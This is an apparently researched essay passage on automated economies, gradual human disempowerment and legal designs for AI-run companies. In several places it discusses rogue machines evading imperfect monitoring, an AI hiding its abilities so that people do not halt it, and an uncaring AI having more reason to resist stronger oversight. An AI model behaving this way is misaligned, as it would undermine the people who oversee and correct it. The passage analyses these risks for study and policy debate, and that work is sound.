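A more common objection is that an economy needs customers. In *AI and the Next Economy*, O'Reilly asks who will buy things if many people lose their pay. The research firm Citrini makes a similar argument under the name "ghost GDP", though Fortune (2026) objects that Citrini assumes the lost wages disappear from the economy for good. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas suggests keeping up demand by giving people a share of the growing income from capital through a public wealth fund.

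If people lose their wages, companies that sell consumer goods such as shoes have a serious problem. But in von Neumann's model, machine makers and energy producers sell to each other, so demand doesn't depend on wages. This two-good economy grows fastest when nobody buys anything for personal use, though it needs a person or some other decision-maker to keep choosing to reinvest.

A reader of the LessWrong series asked who would be buying a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that owners might want weapons to compete with each other, or to remake the world to fit a religion, and that neither project has a natural limit. In these cases, the economy would still trace back to human wants, as Alexander says, but only those of very few people.

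*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a fully automated economy should serve people by producing what they choose to buy. It uses a result from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that, under certain conditions, planning industry centrally is equivalent to letting firms pursue profit. An automated economy could therefore be run by central planning or by profit-seeking firms and still be directed at producing the goods that consumers pay for. The paper proposes a design for such an economy and does not predict that one will emerge. The design gives no weight to the wants of people who have no money.

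Alexander accepts one exception to his argument that all demand is human. A rich philanthropist might set up an automated charity to support mathematics research, with no people in control. Alexander thinks that a charity with 0.1% of the money would have only 0.1% of the influence, and that the rest of the economy would go on serving people.

That share may not stay at 0.1%. Suppose that, in the two-good economy without workers, the charity stops funding mathematicians and reinvests everything, while people consume a fifth of what their holdings produce. The charity's holdings grow by 43% a period and people's by 14%, so after 31 periods the charity owns more than half the economy. This requires one owner that reinvests everything it earns and a legal system that lets it keep its earnings, but no accident or chain of a hundred companies.

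Competition between firms might have a similar effect. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2019) assumes that firms generally try to grow as fast as their surroundings allow. In the extreme case, this pushes wages down to what workers need to survive and work, or to zero if machines are cheaper. But many firms pay dividends, and shareholders often prefer money to further growth, as when they sell a company that is doing well.

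### Whether capital needs human labour

Marxists have a different reason for doubting that capital could do without people. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates new value, and a machine just passes on the value of the labour that went into making it. A fully automated economy could therefore produce any amount of steel without producing new value, so it would have no source of profit.

An article on Resilience, a website about ecology and the economy, accepts that Marx may have gone too far about labour, but still argues that capital as a whole can't accumulate without workers and consumers. If machines made machines at no cost, it argues, no money would be involved and there would be basically no value.

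In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, writing as Marxists, take seriously the possibility that capitalism could in principle continue without human beings. A machine with general intelligence might be able to work as a person does, not just as a tool, and so might also create value.

This dispute is partly about what "value" means. Alexander's two companies would keep digging whether or not their steel counted as value in the Marxist sense. The claim about cost is easier to check, and it seems to be wrong. Machines that make machines still use up machines and energy. Both would be scarce, so firms could still charge one another for them.

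### Machines that put their own copies first

So far, somebody has decided how much to reinvest. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask what happens if the machines decide and some of them choose slightly wrong amounts.

In their model, the software in each machine determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything for people. People can't change the software, but they do control the electricity, whose supply is fixed. Suppose each machine makes 1.5 units of output. An aligned machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and half a unit of consumer goods. Then a copying error produces a rogue machine that makes 1.1 copies and only 0.4 units of goods. If nobody treats it differently, its descendants increase by 10% each generation. As more machines share the same electricity, each makes less, until each can make only its own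 replacement, leaving nothing for people.

Whether the market can prevent this depends on what buyers know about the machines:

- If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, prices can keep rogue machines out. A firm that can't sell the extra copies loses money by making them, so it gives a rogue machine less electricity.
- If buyers can't tell machines apart, the only stable outcome is the one in which people consume nothing.
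- If buyers get an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made, the only stable outcome is still the one in which people consume nothing, however accurate the signal.

Even the first result shows only that suitable prices exist. If all machines sold for the same price, rogue machines would spread even though everyone could identify them.

The third result is surprising, and its proof is short. Let h be the number of copies that a rogue machine makes, and let a be the largest possible error in the signal. An aligned machine makes one copy, so its signal is never above 1 + a. Suppose people scrap every copy whose signal is above that. The rogue machines then multiply each generation by:

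h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the chance that the error is less than x. Suppose the largest error is 0.1, and larger errors are steadily rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and it dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads. Better monitoring stops the 1.01 machine as well, but then a machine that makes even fewer extra copies gets through.

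But the theorem doesn't establish how long this would take. In this example, rogue machines that start as one in a million would take about 2,800 generations to become as numerous as the aligned ones. If the signal is ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading rogue machines would take about 276,000 generations. The proof also depends on errors becoming vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would get caught 5% of the time and die out. So the model gives a good reason to worry about small faults that help a machine multiply, but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe soon enough to matter to people.

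Besides setting prices, people might choose which traits AI systems have. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to animal breeding, in which people select for traits such as docility. It argues that this kind of selection need not favour selfish machines, even in a ruthless market, but accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Ely and Szentes's machines fall between these two cases, since people buy them and can unplug them but can't inspect or retrain them.

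In a later model, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), human population growth depends on what AI systems do. If a fraction f of them act for people and the rest act for themselves, the effect of a given amount of contact with AI is fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋, where β₊ measures the benefit from the first group and β₋ the harm from the second. If β₋ is three times β₊, AI helps the population grow only when more than three quarters of the systems act for people. A rogue minority could therefore be tolerable if it stayed small.

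### How far today's economy is from closure

Labour's share of income is a rough measure of how much an economy relies on people. If 33% of income goes to machines and 5% to natural resources, as in Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the other 62% goes to labour. By this measure, today's economy is about a third of the way to running on machines.

The share probably makes the economy look more independent of people than it is, because it measures what people are paid, and a low-paid task can be as necessary as a high-paid one. If robots did 99% of the work in a steelworks but only people could repair the furnace, the steelworks would still stop without people.

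The measure can also be wrong in the other direction. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines reproduce themselves without labour, but people still help to make consumer goods, and labour's share of income stays constant. Robots could run all the mines and machine factories while most income went to nurses and hairdressers. So the more useful figure would be labour's share in the industries needed to make more machines.

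Engineers have a different measure, the closure ratio, which is the share of its own parts that a self-reproducing factory can make. They can measure this share by weight. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a study conducted in the summer of 1980, considered such factories. Its chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, which could then build further copies.

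A high closure ratio may help less than it seems to. Suppose a 100-tonne lunar factory can make all its own parts except 4 tonnes of chips and motors, so its closure ratio is 96%. If rockets from Earth bring 40 tonnes of these parts a year, the Moon can gain only ten factories a year, whether it already has ten or ten thousand. The missing 4% limits growth as the missing workers did in the two-good economy.

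One test of whether the economy could run without people is to remove them from its list of supplies and see which processes could continue. This is more useful than measuring closure by weight, which leaves out the work people contribute. By weight, the world economy is already almost completely closed, because no parts arrive from other planets. Without people, power stations and data centres might run for a while, but they need repairs, and people still do most of those. Even the shops with AI managers needed people to stock the shelves. No one has shown that a chain of production running from the mine to a finished machine could replace all its own equipment without people. By this test, today's economy is much further from closure than labour's share of income suggests.

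### Growth without an aim

If engineers built such a chain, it would be a clear case of self-maintenance, because its machines would produce the energy they run on without any human work. It would come closer to closure than any firm does now.

An economy that could run and grow without people would not necessarily make its decisions in order to survive. Von Neumann's model contains no decisions. If a storm destroyed half the power stations, someone could calculate the best way to recover, but nothing in the model would detect the damage or send machines to repair it. In a real automated economy, prices might bring about some of the recovery, because energy would become expensive and firms would profit from building power stations. But each firm would be pursuing its own profits, and the trading programs of 2010 showed how firms that protect themselves can leave a market without usable prices.

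The worst outcome in Ely and Szentes's model is another example. The economy ends up with as many machines as the electricity can support, although none of the machines aims at that number. If the electricity supply fell by a tenth, each machine would make slightly less than one replacement on average. The number of machines would fall by a tenth and then stabilize, without anything in the economy detecting the shortage.

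## How an institution's ends could part from human interests

As long as the parcel company needs its drivers, it has to treat them fairly well, even if its owner cares only about staying in business.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because none of them has ever been able to do without people, and that AI could change this step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

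1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they depend on human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the dependence.
4. It also weakens deliberate steering, since people who have no wages to spend and no work to withhold have less to steer with.
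5. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
6. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely.
7. So people could permanently lose their influence over what happens to them, and in the worst case the means to stay alive.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the effect of dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Pensioners are an awkward case for the argument because they do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and politicians compete for their votes. One could reply that these governments still need workers, who expect to grow old and don't want their parents to go hungry. But votes seem to protect pensioners too, so the argument can't be that people lose all their influence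 as soon as employers stop needing them.

### Economy, culture and state

Most people get money by working. Kulveit and colleagues put pay for labour at about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70%, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, dockers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. If AI replaces most of this labour, the money will stop reaching workers unless governments redistribute it.

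Firms might hand work over to AI even if their managers disliked the result, because rivals that did so would otherwise undercut them. Expectations could speed this up. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have more reason to buy the AI.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits. But their share of total spending shrinks, so a smaller and smaller part of the economy serves them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and some necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

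One account of culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and some spread by exploiting people rather than helping them. Until now, a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work might keep such a custom going without any human followers.

One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and unrelated models now fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but people did most of the spreading, so it doesn't show that this could happen without human help.

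States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why states extended schooling and political rights, and point out that even dictators depend on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI in its offices and police force would lose these reasons for restraint one at a time. Elections might continue, with politicians voting on AI-drafted laws that few people could understand.

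### Using one system to correct another

If AI cuts people's wages, a government could tax the companies that profit and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer need them for revenue. The payments would make people less poor, but they would have to trust a government that had less reason to listen to them.

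More generally, they argue that the links between economy, culture and state can carry influence in any direction, for good or bad. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes, so the same links also carried a correction. The premise that losses spread from one system to another therefore describes what could happen, and perhaps what becomes more likely as companies grow richer relative to voters. It doesn't show that corrections will always fail.

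### What a purpose would add

In this argument, managers, ministers and customers each do what suits them, and together their choices leave people with less influence. The argument doesn't require an institution to have a purpose. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing an intrinsic purpose in one of their worst cases, where they imagine states "optimizing for their own persistence and power".

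If an institution did aim at its own survival, people would find it harder to correct, and its behavior would differ observably from that of an institution that aimed only at profit. Suppose a largely AI-run lender makes most of its money by extending the terms of loans that borrowers can't repay, and the government taxes away the profit on these extensions. Any lender might then switch to another product, so one switch would be weak evidence that this lender aimed to survive. But if it kept finding ways around new obstacles even when its owners would earn more by closing it, survival would explain its behavior better than profit would.

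The two lenders would also resist different measures. Suppose the regulator proposes a £10 million fine and, separately, a legal power to close the lender if it breaks the rules again. A profit-seeking lender that intends to obey the rules should lobby mainly against the fine. A survival-seeking lender might accept the fine and lobby mainly against the power to close it.

Suppose the government changes incentives so that no manager, owner or supplier gains when a borrower gets trapped in debt. If those incentives caused the problem, it should fade. But it could persist if the lender's credit models and budget rules selected whatever brought in next month's cash. Old habits can also outlast their causes, so the telling sign of such selection would be new practices that trapped borrowers as the old ones did.

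Changing incentives is enough only when incentives are the whole cause. Otherwise, somebody would have to change what keeps the lender in business. The AI-managed shops tested so far have shown nothing like this persistence and have had trouble staying open.

### A bargaining model of people and AI

Being needed may protect people, whether or not institutions have purposes. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies how much protection it gives, using a model in which people and AI bargain over resources. Mutualism is the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people benefit if they are better off than they were before AI, and the AI benefits if it does better than it would without people.

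The model makes these assumptions:

- There is one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest.
- AI makes resources more productive in people's hands, so they need only a share xₕ to be as well off as before. If resources become three times as productive, xₕ is a third.
- The AI's output is its share of the resources multiplied by its capability, κ (kappa).
- The AI reaches this output only if people get at least a share x̄, enough to keep human work and institutions going. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ (theta) of that amount, so θ measures its independence from people.
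- The AI gives people's welfare a weight α (alpha), which Mohseni calls its alignment. At α = 0 it cares only about its own output.

The main theorem concerns an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Some division of the resources leaves both sides better off if and only if:

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ)

If the AI keeps everything and does without people, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x, large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). The AI gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, and people gain only if x is more than xₕ.

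Suppose xₕ is a third and x̄ is smaller. An AI that could produce half its potential output alone would give up to half the resources to keep people's help, so any share between a third and a half suits both sides. An AI that could produce 80% alone would give up at most a fifth, less than the third people need. The AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect this result because it multiplies the AI's output both with and without people.

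People might also have leverage because they can do damage. Let γ be the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed and people acted against it. The AI would then accept people receiving a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. If it were completely independent of people, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output to secure the third they need. As the AI becomes more capable, a fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of that output. An AI that shares output only to avoid damage would be better off without people, so Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism.

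Even when a mutually beneficial deal exists, bargaining may not produce it. People will accept any deal that is better for them than no deal, and without one they might be worse off than before AI existed. Suppose they would lose half their former welfare if bargaining broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then keep them close to that level, even if it could produce nothing without them. Being needed therefore guarantees people some payment, but they could still end up worse off than before AI.

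Mohseni's computed example follows an AI whose capability rises a thousandfold while its independence rises from 10% to 100%. Its bargaining power also grows, as does the harm to people if bargaining fails. A mutually beneficial deal remains possible until 63% of the way along this path. But people fall below their pre-AI welfare at 27%, because they bargain from a weak position even though the AI could still produce only about a third of its potential output without them. The path is illustrative, with assumed values and no dates attached.

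Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial division existed in 62.3% of them, but an AI that didn't care about people at all agreed to such a division in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

### How much depends on insatiable goals

Once the AI no longer needs people, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. With nearly all the bargaining power on the AI's side, the alignment it needs is:

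α* = κ / (κ + u′)

Here u′ is how much people gain from a little more of the resources when they are exactly as well off as before AI, which is about 1.1 in the example. An AI with a capability of 1 then needs an alignment of about 0.48, while a capability of 10 requires 0.90 and a capability of 1,000 requires 0.999. The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, but the required alignment rises with capability in any units.

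This rise towards perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. When Mohseni removed this premise, the share of combinations of values that required an alignment of 0.9 or more fell from about 42% to zero. The rise also stops if people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's.

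The main theorem relies on a weaker assumption of the same kind, that the AI can always use slightly more resources. If half the resources were enough to satisfy its goal completely, it could leave the rest to people, whether or not it needed them.

### Whether the results apply to institutions

The model's equations would be the same if the bargaining party were an AI-run institution and θ were the share of its output it could produce without people. Mohseni also suggests a reading in which AI remains a tool, people bargain with its owners instead, and α is how much the owners care about everyone else.

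An institution that steers only towards survival may not have an insatiable goal. A company can secure enough cash for next month's wages, and could then leave the remaining resources alone. Competition might force it to keep growing to survive, but many firms pay out their profits instead. So the result about near-perfect alignment applies only to institutions that need or seek unlimited growth.

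In another respect, institutions could be harder on people than the model suggests. The parcel company doesn't bargain with humanity as a whole, and it needs some drivers but no particular one. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs what they supply. People gain from being needed only when nobody can undercut them, as when a union negotiates for all the drivers.

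People have more power to harm a firm than they would have to harm an advanced AI, because a court can dissolve even a very productive company. In the model's terms, γ is close to its maximum for a firm. No court has that power over a state, and nobody can dissolve an economy. The theorem therefore fits states and economies better than firms, although a state or an economy is harder to treat as a single party with one goal.

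One of Mohseni's results requires no bargaining. Suppose firms grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and fair firms leave a third to people while unfair firms leave nothing. If inspectors catch half of the unfair firms and confiscate half of what the caught firms hold, the expected penalty is a quarter. That is less than the third that fair firms give up, so unfair firms grow faster and eventually take over. No firm has to want anything for this to happen, but success must depend on what firms keep.

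### Indifference and opposition

An institution is indifferent to people if its ends give their welfare no weight. It is opposed to them if it does better when they are worse off or have less control. Indifference alone can do great harm. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they stopped breeding and feeding animals they didn't need.

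Most of the argument for gradual disempowerment concerns institutions that are indifferent to human interests. A data centre's owner who outbids a town for electricity, for example, isn't trying to deprive the residents of power. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that actively oppose human interests mainly in their extreme scenarios, such as a state that treats human decisions as a security risk and designs its procedures to avoid them.

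Mohseni accepts that an AI could have no need of people and still leave them no worse off, if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. The harm from indifference comes from competing with people for the same land, energy and materials. So the harm depends on how much an AI or an institution uses, as well as on whether it needs people.

An institution would need a reason to act against people, and their power to close it could be one. Suppose an institution steers towards survival and no longer needs people's work, but a government can still shut it down. Weakening the government would then make the institution more likely to survive, and it would lose little by doing so. According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if people can't threaten the AI.

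Mohseni derives something similar for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. If people value being able to correct the AI, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability, they end up better off than before AI only if:

α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Here ρ (rho) is the chance that people correct the AI when they have full control, g is the value of the goal it would lose, and c is the weight people put on control. With g at 1 and c at 0.5, a 10% chance of correction requires an alignment of at least 0.17, while a 50% chance requires at least 0.5. More effective oversight gives an uncaring AI more reason to resist it. The danger of opposition may therefore be greatest during the transition, when an institution can do without people but they can still close it, while the danger of indifference may grow after people lose that ability.

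### States that live on oil

States with a lot of oil are the nearest thing to a real test of whether depending on people makes an institution responsive to them. These states, which political scientists call rentier states, can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an illustration but don't test whether oil money made them less responsive.

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need their labour. This looks wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free health care, schools and public jobs for citizens. A government that doesn't need taxes might still provide for people materially while giving them little say.

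Most of the research concerns people's say in government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for differences such as income and religion, he found that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for a say in government, oil money pays for repression, and oil wealth doesn't bring the social changes that usually accompany growth. Only the first is close to the claim that states listen to people because states need tax revenue.

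Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that states with oil might differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow each country over time, and compared its path with the one it would probably have taken without the resource. They found that becoming more reliant on oil or minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and some of their tests suggested it made them slightly more democratic.

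Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined this evidence in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after that change, and argued that analyzing two centuries of data together had hidden the effect. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money goes directly to the government. Profits from AI would go first to companies, so the comparison with oil might fit a state that owned its AI industry better than one that had to tax it.

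In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui avoided some of the problems with earlier comparisons by looking at when countries discovered oil and how much they found. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after three decades. His estimates were less precise when he measured oil per person.

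Much of this evidence is about autocracies that stay autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the research gives some support to the claim that a government that doesn't need taxes can more easily refuse people the vote, but much less to the claim that it will take the vote away from people who already have it.

Smaller studies test the mechanism more directly. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel reported an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the government chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods would get a property tax campaign. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. This shows that taxation leads people to demand more from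 the government, but it doesn't show whether officials meet those demands.

*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Luis Martínez, 2023) compares extra revenue from property taxes with extra revenue from oil royalties in Colombian municipalities, and finds that the tax money improved local services more. The study covers only one country, where mayors answer to voters in both cases, but the result is consistent with governments being more careful with money they have to collect from their own citizens.

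The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate the danger from AI. Oil states still need soldiers, clerks and large numbers of workers, many of them foreign, and AI might remove that need as well. But many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI have long had elections and independent courts, which most oil states did not have when they found oil.

### What conversations with an AI assistant can show

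*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also examines what it calls disempowerment, using 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the word means different things in the two papers.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An AI could cause this in conversation by confirming a delusion, telling her whether she is a good person, or writing every message she sends to her boyfriend. The researchers usually couldn't see a user's real values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for such harm.

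Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting somebody's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the AI had written. There were signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to say what happened. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

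Claude models did the rating. More than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's, but the scale had only four steps, so this is a fairly lenient test.

None of this measures anyone's influence over an institution. Suppose a driver loses her job to a self-driving van, understands exactly why, and writes an honest letter of complaint that nobody needs to answer. She is a clear example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but she isn't disempowered in the sense Sharma and colleagues use. A shareholder who controls a large company and believes everything a flattering chatbot tells him is disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense, but he isn't an example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Evidence about institutions would have to come from other measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, or whether governments still change course when voters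 object.

Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which has some bearing on consumer choice. If people like a product that makes them worse at pursuing what they value, their purchases won't push its maker to change it. But the ratings came only from users who chose to give feedback, and they concern one kind of product.

### Whether people would let it happen

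Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out society's response. Jedlička says that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people watch their influence disappear without organising against it. History suggests that they would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI.

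People's expectations can also change what happens. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails even if it was sound. A prediction of disempowerment could work the other way, by alarming people enough to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by people anticipating very advanced AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. This break could slow, redirect or stop AI. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States, because their laws and politics differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a global and permanent loss.

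The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is partly unfair. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that people might use to stop them. They also argue that AI surveillance and policing would make revolution harder. But they spend far more time on why resistance would fail than on how people would resist.

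Other work suggests why resistance might be weak. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no revolt, because automation at first makes people's lives better and resistance seems pointless. Many displaced workers get generous severance pay. By the time the pattern is obvious, AI systems run so much of the economy that it would collapse if they were switched off. The scenario is coherent, but it isn't evidence that people would behave this way.

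Sahoo (2026) proposed a social mechanism in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, before Jedlička's critique appeared. AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic short-term problems to the top of the political agenda. Governments move money and experts from long-term planning to the latest emergency, and the planners leave. Officials then have to rely more on AI because fewer of them can do the work, and the values built into the AI become harder to change. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't count as forecasts, but the mechanism explains how a society could lose control despite being full of angry argument.

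The best reply to Jedlička is probably that most forms of resistance work because institutions depend on people, and AI removes that dependence. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd matters only if the government needs soldiers. The machine-breakers are also a weak precedent for resistance, since Jedlička concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. Jedlička also accepts that a gradual decline could go on for a long time before people revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

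This reply works only if resistance comes late. Jedlička's point about anticipation is that people might resist early, while they still have leverage. Mohseni models a simple version of this with two periods, where people can halt AI development after the first. They do so if they expect the later deal to leave them worse off than the present one, even when both sides could have gained from continuing on better terms. But they have to know what is coming. In another of Mohseni's models, a highly capable AI hides its abilities because people would halt it if they knew, so people can't rely on tests to decide when to act.

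So the disagreement is largely about timing. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when studios still needed people to write scripts. The parcel company's drivers could win similar limits before the owner buys self-driving vans, but a strike the year after would hardly delay deliveries.

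## Legal and institutional means of keeping institutions dependent on people

If people's influence comes partly from being needed, laws can preserve it only by protecting needs that outlast the automation of the work.

Suppose the parcel company has automated its work but still needs three things from people: somebody to carry parcels up narrow staircases, a human director to sign its yearly return, and a licence that the town's residents renew by vote every three years. A better robot will replace the person on the stairs. The law requires the director to be human, but the company can pay a retired neighbour £50 a month to sign whatever it sends him. The licence is harder to get around, because only residents can vote and bribing thousands of them would be expensive and illegal. The company's best option is to persuade the national government to abolish local licences.

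These cases suggest that people keep their influence over an institution when it needs something only they can give, and when it can't replace that thing, buy it cheaply or rewrite the rule that creates the need.

In the staircase example, people are needed for their skill, so a better machine could end that need but lobbying couldn't. A legal requirement for people, such as a licence or a vote, holds however capable machines become, but only until lobbying gets the law changed. As AI improves, more of people's influence will therefore have to rest on law.

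People must also be able to refuse without serious harm to themselves. If the company delivered all the town's medicines and had no rival, residents would be unlikely to vote to close it.

### A company with nobody in it

Company law may already allow an institution to do without human members. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. An LLC's owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in a private operating agreement. The method has four steps:

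1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. She resigns.

The company could then own property, sign contracts and go to court, with no person in charge of it. Regulators could still act against it.

Lawyers dispute whether the company would survive the fourth step. Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not accept it, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies that a definition can't override the statute's working provisions, which let some companies continue for a time after their last member leaves. Virginia's statute allows companies to begin without members and sets no default time limit for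 replacing the last member after they leave. No court seems to have ruled on a company set up this way, so its legality remains uncertain.

Bayern shows how a founder could make an LLC's members powerless even if courts insisted on having them. She could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If she pays 20 of them to always vote no, at most 980 can agree, which is too few to change anything.

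Under the design rule, a legal requirement to have members gives people almost no influence, because the company can use another company as its member or pay strangers to be members. A useful law would require a human being with the practical power to overrule the program or close the company.

### Human owners for AI-run companies

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. AI agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish, so a victim may be unable to find out whose agent did the damage. The A-corp is meant to solve this problem.

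If the parcel company were an A-corp, its owner would enter her name in a public register and give the AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can act for the company. The manager could give a route-planning agent a credential that covers only fuel, up to £200 a day. A garage would check the credential against the register before selling the fuel, and the agent could not use it to buy a van. Each action would leave a record leading back to the company and its owner. She would normally risk only what she had invested, though courts could make her pay more if, for example, she had used the company for fraud.

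Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. An A-corp would own the money and computing that its agents need for their goals, so a fine would make those goals harder to achieve. A manager that gave the key to agents with different aims would risk losing everything. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and "die", leaving those whose agents work toward the same goals.

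This approach deliberately uses selection among organisations, and it might well make A-corps respond to fines. But a company that responds to fines because it tries to keep its resources also has a reason to resist anyone who can close it, which could make it harder to govern.

In response to the charge that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that someone will receive the gains from automation with or without A-corps, perhaps the few companies that develop AI. A-corps' assets would be visible, so governments could tax them and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

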